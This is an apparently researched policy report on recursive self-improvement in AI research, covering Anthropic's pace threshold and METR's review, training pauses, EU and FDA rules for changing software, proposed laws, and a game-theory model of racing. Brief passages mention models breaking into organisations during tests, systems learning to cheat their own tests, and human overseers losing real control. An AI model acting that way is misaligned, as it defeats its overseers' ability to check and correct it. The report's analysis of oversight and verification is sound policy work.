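METR's most important objection was that showing a model can't replace a researcher doesn't rule out dangerous acceleration. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress could speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that anyone had used it to automate a dangerous field of research in the months since its release. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the risk report alone did not give readers enough evidence to tell.

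The review also shows some limits of outside checking. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it removed nothing from the review. METR says it aims to restrict such rights in future to the removal of sensitive information. METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

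By the autumn, the dispute had moved from ability to pace. Anthropic once set the ability threshold at automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The later wording requires a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, which is much harder. No Claude model seems close to that, so the threshold for pace now matters first.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the pace threshold means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Zinner sets out the full test:

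1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two.
2. The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. The trend, if it continues, seems likely to accelerate further.

The second baseline can raise the threshold substantially. On Anthropic's capability index, progress had risen from about 15 points a year to about 29. If the fastest extended period before AI assistance had averaged 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36 points a year instead of 30. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic's progress only looks fast now because it was slow before, but it doesn't help if progress was slow throughout the earlier period.

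The third condition can be met even if AI doesn't double the pace by itself. If the pace had doubled, the 1.7-fold effect of AI implied by METR's estimates would be enough.

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) finds noticeably less conviction in this judgement than in the previous report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

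Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the risk to investors. Its position changed quickly:

| Date (2026) | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
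| 10 November | Anthropic had met the threshold |

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic still said that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company did not then expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

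Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her view is compatible with her colleagues' doubts about July, because Anthropic finished training several stronger models between July and October.

The last two statements in the table are also compatible, because the first is about one model and Anthropic based the second "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A threshold that takes expectations into account has a clear advantage, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. A company that waited for proof from benchmark scores could be two model generations late.

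But an expectation is harder for anyone else to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models during its assessment, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had said on 5 November that the company's own analysis, planned for the coming weeks, would cover where it stood against the threshold.

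People also disagree about what crossing Anthropic's pace threshold would mean. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball asks who specified the "well-specified tasks" on which METR measured progress. He suspects that human researchers usually did, following goals set by managers. That is a fair point about autonomy, but the threshold doesn't require autonomy. A company could cross it with people still making every important decision, and those people would have half as much time to check each advance.

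### Pauses, promised and actual

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's own policy used to contain something close to a requirement. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide them.

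Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace. But the change removes the commitment in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

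Anthropic's old pledge was less binding than it appeared to readers. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

Companies paused some training in 2026, mostly because of incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* links OpenAI's decision to slow development in August to the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported another pause in training at OpenAI, which said it would resume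 only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later.

These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work when they want to. But they are weak evidence that thresholds work, because a threshold should cause a company to act before anything goes wrong.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. He said the delay had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

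In Burtsev's model, with an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes about 23 months to double. Adding the full 14 days to every cycle raises that to about 25 months, and adding the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same essay would raise it to between 30 and 34. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The wait does give people time to examine a model before it starts work on the next one.

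### Who can hold a company to its policy

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Ball, despite his doubts about the METR study, also supports requiring the largest companies to embed evaluators.

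The pledge addresses a weakness in thresholds, since the company that sets one usually also decides whether it has crossed it. METR's estimate of the acceleration came from a separate project, but it shows what evaluators can learn when they have access. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full access promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, an evaluator who finds that a company has crossed a threshold may not be able to stop a training run or tell the public everything.

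Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, and it approves the reviewers. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also reads it as describing a business that will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at "closing the loop", his shorthand for recursive self-improvement. The people who decide whether to slow recursive self-improvement therefore have a strong financial reason to continue it.

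thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model crosses a threshold without seeming harmful, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic's statement of 10 November counts partly against this, because the company declared its threshold met when it could have gone on calling the evidence uncertain. The same filing describes Anthropic as still "evaluating the implications" of having met it, a question that a threshold set in advance should already have answered.

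## Laws and policy proposals

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. A company can't rewrite a law that way, but most AI laws apply to products, and self-improvement happens mainly inside companies, before there is a product to regulate. Product regulators have already dealt with one part of the problem, how to approve software that will later change.

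### Approving changes in advance

A test of version 1 of a program is weak evidence about version 50. Regulators could require a new approval for every update, but that would also delay updates that fix faults. EU and US law use a similar compromise, in which the maker describes certain changes in advance and the first assessment covers them too.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment and some medical devices. If a high-risk system keeps learning in use, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. For example, a recruitment program might rank applicants and learn from the records of the people an employer hires. If it starts by underrating applicants from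 one town, the employer hires few of them, and the program gets few examples that could correct its mistake.

The rule addresses bias and sets no numerical limit. It may not cover a system that learns to cheat on its own tests.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes in a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider set them in advance and documented them at the first assessment, so an agent that adjusted its weights within those limits would not need a new one. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that can require a new assessment, so an agent that replaced its own control code could need one.

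For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself, so it both writes the list of permitted changes and decides whether the system complies.

These rules don't fully apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 43, but providers have little to assess until the requirements apply.

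Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards. This could be awkward for the provider of a system that changes a little every week, who would have to decide when the small changes had added up to a significant one.

### A feeding-tube checker and its plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of the same idea, the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts:

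1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. A plan can cover updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically.

The December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance gives the example of a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but a plan could, for instance, set a target of 90 per cent for a program that currently finds 85 per cent of misplaced tubes.

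The manufacturer retrains the model on new images, following the protocol. The new version reaches 90 per cent and works as well on the additional machines as on the old ones. The manufacturer updates the label, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

Later, the manufacturer uses the same images to train the model to spot a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan didn't mention it and the FDA has never considered the risks of using the program for that purpose, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission.

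Two of the other examples are closer to problems in self-improvement loops. In one, a manufacturer retrains a hospital alarm to detect when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that it can now also predict instability. Nobody had planned for that ability, so the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new submission. In the other, a manufacturer makes a change that its plan allows but needs a new submission because it tests the change against a different reference standard. A plan therefore fixes how changes are tested as well as which changes are allowed, which limits the improvement.

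The hospital alarm's plan also limits how much detection can worsen over many updates. It lets the manufacturer reduce false alarms only if the alarm still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. Suppose the permitted loss is one percentage point. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points. Comparing every update with the original limits the total loss to about one point. AI developers could likewise keep an early model and its test results as a fixed baseline.

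The plans have legal force because departing from one can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised change plans but no device that adapts continuously.

A frontier AI company could write a plan like this for a loop that speeds up kernels, because the permitted changes and the test are easy to specify. A plan for a general-purpose model would be much harder to write, because companies train better language models in large part to get abilities they didn't plan, which are the exception in a feeding-tube checker. The FDA also controls when a manufacturer can sell a device, while an AI company can use a new model for its own research without selling it.

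### Laws on frontier developers

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which includes loss of control among the risks they should assess.

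These duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, although a company that plans to release a model has to prepare for the duties while developing it. The duties probably wouldn't cover a model that a company used only for its own research. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office enter business premises in the EU, examine records and question staff when it supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. These powers don't extend the Act to models that never reach the market.

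California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks "resulting from internal use" of their models. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act is very similar and also covers internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

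SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition fits a cyberattack better than a self-improvement loop, which could make each model slightly worse at following safety rules without causing such an incident for years. A company could therefore reasonably disagree with the state about whether it had to report the problem.

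Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written by Dean Ball in February 2026, discusses two criticisms of the state laws, which are that they let each company decide which safeguards to use and that they include no way to check whether a company follows its own policy. Ball is not very worried about the first, because he doubts that officials know enough to write better technical standards and thinks bad ones could make AI less safe. He considers the second a serious gap.

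Ball draws a comparison with company accounts. If companies had to publish their income but nobody audited the figures, investors would have little reason to trust them. The first OpenAI release under SB 53's transparency rules, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to an argument online over the company's safety policy, and no auditor could settle it. Ball proposes private auditors with public oversight. He estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 per cent of revenue on average, though he got this figure from an AI tool and only roughly checked it.

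The comparison with financial audits is imperfect because financial auditors work from accounting rules that apply to every company. Under SB 53, an AI auditor would mostly check a company against rules it wrote itself. A company with a weak policy could pass easily, while one with an ambitious policy might fail.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding".

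### Proposals for reporting and thresholds

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in October, identifies three things that AI companies don't report systematically: the share of research that AI does, the amount of computing used for experiments that AI directs, and how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated.

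These three figures would be more informative together than separately. Suppose a company reports that AI does half of its research work. If AI directs 5 per cent of the experiments and supplies almost none of the useful ideas, people are still running the research and AI is mostly doing the routine work. If AI directs 60 per cent of the experiments and supplies 40 per cent of the useful ideas the following year, control has begun to shift, even if AI still does half of the work. The share of useful ideas would be the hardest figure to collect, because a researcher and a model may develop an idea together and nobody may remember which of them thought of it.

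Sarma and colleagues are also concerned about security, because AI research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents might not need to steal anything, because the agent could subtly influence the development of later systems.

The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends incident reporting, whistleblower protections and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. Whistleblowers are especially useful here because a company's staff may be the only people who see an internal model.

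The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is an attempt to decide in advance how to act on reported information. The institute, a US non-profit, expects self-improvement to develop through many small gains in models, tools and the software that connects them, without a single breakthrough to serve as a warning. It points out that there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

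The initiative therefore aims to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to set risk thresholds and work out who should do what when a system reaches them. Shared thresholds would improve on company policies that require very different increases in pace. It makes sense to involve developers because they have much of the necessary information, but they also have a reason to argue for thresholds they won't reach soon.

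### Slowing down or prohibiting

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for international tools to slow frontier AI development if necessary. The argument for international tools is that a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the claim that AI companies are moving rapidly towards fully automated research, but considered part of the case less clear.

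The Institute for Progress proposes conditional pacing. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into making further automation safer, making society more resilient, running existing models for customers, or building applications.

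This would cost less than a general slowdown because the chips would stay in use, but it would be difficult to enforce. A company runs its research agents on the same kind of chips that it uses to answer customers' questions, so a regulator would have to know what the models were doing as well as how many chips were running them.

Others want to prohibit autonomous self-improvement. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This would prohibit a system from changing itself without anyone's approval, but a researcher could still use an AI tool to write training code. Read strictly, the proposal would also prohibit harmless forms of self-improvement, such as a program that tunes its own speed overnight.

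One reason to prohibit recursive self-improvement is that nobody can yet say which safeguards would be enough. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an AI safety event that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Some people suggested fixing security flaws in software first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align much more advanced AI, and one suggestion was to make sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list.

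Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might stall, or it might accelerate and lead to a stronger version of present AI, an AI that acts directly in the physical world, or one whose reasoning people can't follow at all. Better cybersecurity might help greatly with a stronger version of present AI, but hardly at all with an AI whose reasoning people can't follow. He wants people to understand these possibilities more clearly before anyone starts the process, though he doesn't call for a permanent ban.

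A commentary in the National Law Review suggests a narrower rule that would require companies to document human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor. Companies would also have to name a senior person who answers for the system's conduct and has the authority to pause it, as stockbrokers already do for trading software.

### Is human control enough?

Ball agrees that people should stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to ensure this worldwide. But in Hyperdimensional he objects to rules against using AI to improve AI, which in his terms would prohibit weak recursion in order to prevent strong recursion.

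He accepts that weak recursion could make AI much more dangerous within a year or so, for example in chemistry and code-breaking. But the same progress could produce new medicines and materials. AI companies also rely on AI to monitor agents, find security flaws and study how models work, so a ban could make their systems harder to control. He therefore prefers rules for companies, such as requirements to report misalignment incidents even when they caused no harm, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo outside audits of their safety practices.

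This is a good argument against a broad ban. It is less convincing as a reason to regulate only the loss of control, because people may lose control gradually without deciding to give it up. Conitzer considers a process in which AI does all the work and people only approve each step. At some point they may stop understanding what they are approving and let the process continue because the AI produces arguments that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to accept the label, engineers are unlikely to overrule a system that has more information than they do about the model it is designing.

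The National Law Review commentary argues that human oversight works only if a person can intervene early enough to affect the outcome, and that in recursive self-improvement the current system may already have made the most important decisions about the next one.

A rule that applies only after people lose control could therefore come too late, and requiring a person to sign off on every change wouldn't show that people were still in control. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, most of the extra human reviews approved the change without comment. Ball's standard of control "in actual fact" needs a test, which could involve planting faults to see whether human reviewers, as well as AI checkers, catch them. If the reviewers began to miss most of the faults, the company would have to slow the loop down or let AI make fewer of the changes.

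That is a limit on using AI to improve AI, though far from a ban, so the disagreement is mostly about when limits should begin. Ball would probably want evidence that control is failing before imposing them, while supporters of a stricter rule would want evidence that control works before allowing recursive self-improvement.

### Conitzer's game

Two companies might each start recursive self-improvement because they expected the other to, even if both thought it was too dangerous. Conitzer uses a game to work out when this would happen. The two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide once whether to start, without seeing the other's choice. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing. It also causes expected damage r, which both players suffer equally.

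In the first version, the damage adds up if both start. Each cell gives A's payoff, followed by B's:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's own payoff by 1 − r. A purely self-interested player therefore starts if r is below 1 and holds back if it is above 1. Conitzer works through three values:

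| Damage r | Best choice for each player | Payoff to each if both start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Start | 1/2 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did |
| 3/2 | Hold back | −2 | Neither starts |

The middle row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In this version of the game, it occurs only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If the danger is greater than that, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player.

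The second version assumes that the risk is shared. Either recursive self-improvement always leads to disaster or it never does, so a second attempt adds no further danger. If both players start, each now gets 1 − r. With r at 3/2, the payoffs are:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A should too, because 0 is better than −1/2. If B starts, A should also start, because the danger is already there and starting at least gives A the benefit. Both outcomes are stable, but both players are better off if neither starts.

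Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. He thinks the neighbours would end up in this situation mainly out of habit, because they always lit small candles before only large ones were available. AI companies may likewise expect one another to go ahead because they always have.

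The two versions need different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r at 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by cheating even if the other keeps its promise. Trust doesn't remove this incentive, so the agreement needs a penalty. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be greater than 1/2 to deter cheating.

In the shared-risk version, a player has no reason to cheat if it is confident enough that the other will hold back. Let q be the probability that the other does so. Holding back gives an expected payoff of −(1 − q)r, while starting always gives 1 − r, so holding back is better when

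q > 1/r

When r is 3/2, each player must be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. When r is 3, the threshold falls to one-third, so players need less trust the more dangerous they believe self-improvement to be. They need more trust in each other when there are more players. With six companies and r at 3/2, each must be more than two-thirds sure that all five others will hold back, which means being about 92 per cent sure of each one if their decisions are independent.

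Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. The game also assumes that both players agree on r, suffer the same damage and choose only once. Disagreement about r could be the biggest practical problem. A company that believed r was 1/4 would start in either version, even if it was sure its rivals would hold back, so inspections couldn't change its mind. Better evidence about the danger might.

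### What an agreement would have to verify

In the game, starting is as clear as pressing a button. Conitzer notes that real development may not have such a moment unless people create one by defining a red line. A line against any use of AI in AI research would be useless, because every leading company has already crossed it. A line against training a successor without human approval would be clearer, but inspectors would need to establish at least three things:

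| What inspectors need to know | Possible evidence | How a company could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large computers are | Chip sales, electricity use and site visits | Use undeclared chips or rent them abroad |
| What the computers are doing | Records of training runs, experiments and research agents | Record research as work for customers |
| Whether people are making the decisions | Approvals, rejections and planted faults | Have staff approve everything the AI proposes |

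Chips are the easiest of the three to check because they are physical objects and use a lot of power. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a self-improvement loop needs, so a limit on computing power alone would become weaker over time. The other two checks require access to records that companies consider their most valuable secrets.

Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch violations early. If each cycle of improvement takes two weeks, a company that broke the agreement just after a six-monthly inspection could complete about 13 cycles before the next one. Continuous monitoring would solve this, but it would give a rival's inspectors a constant view of the research.

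METR had Anthropic's cooperation for eleven weeks and could still give only a wide range for the speed-up. Inspectors checking whether people approved each new model might have an easier question to answer, but a rival government would probably give them much less access.
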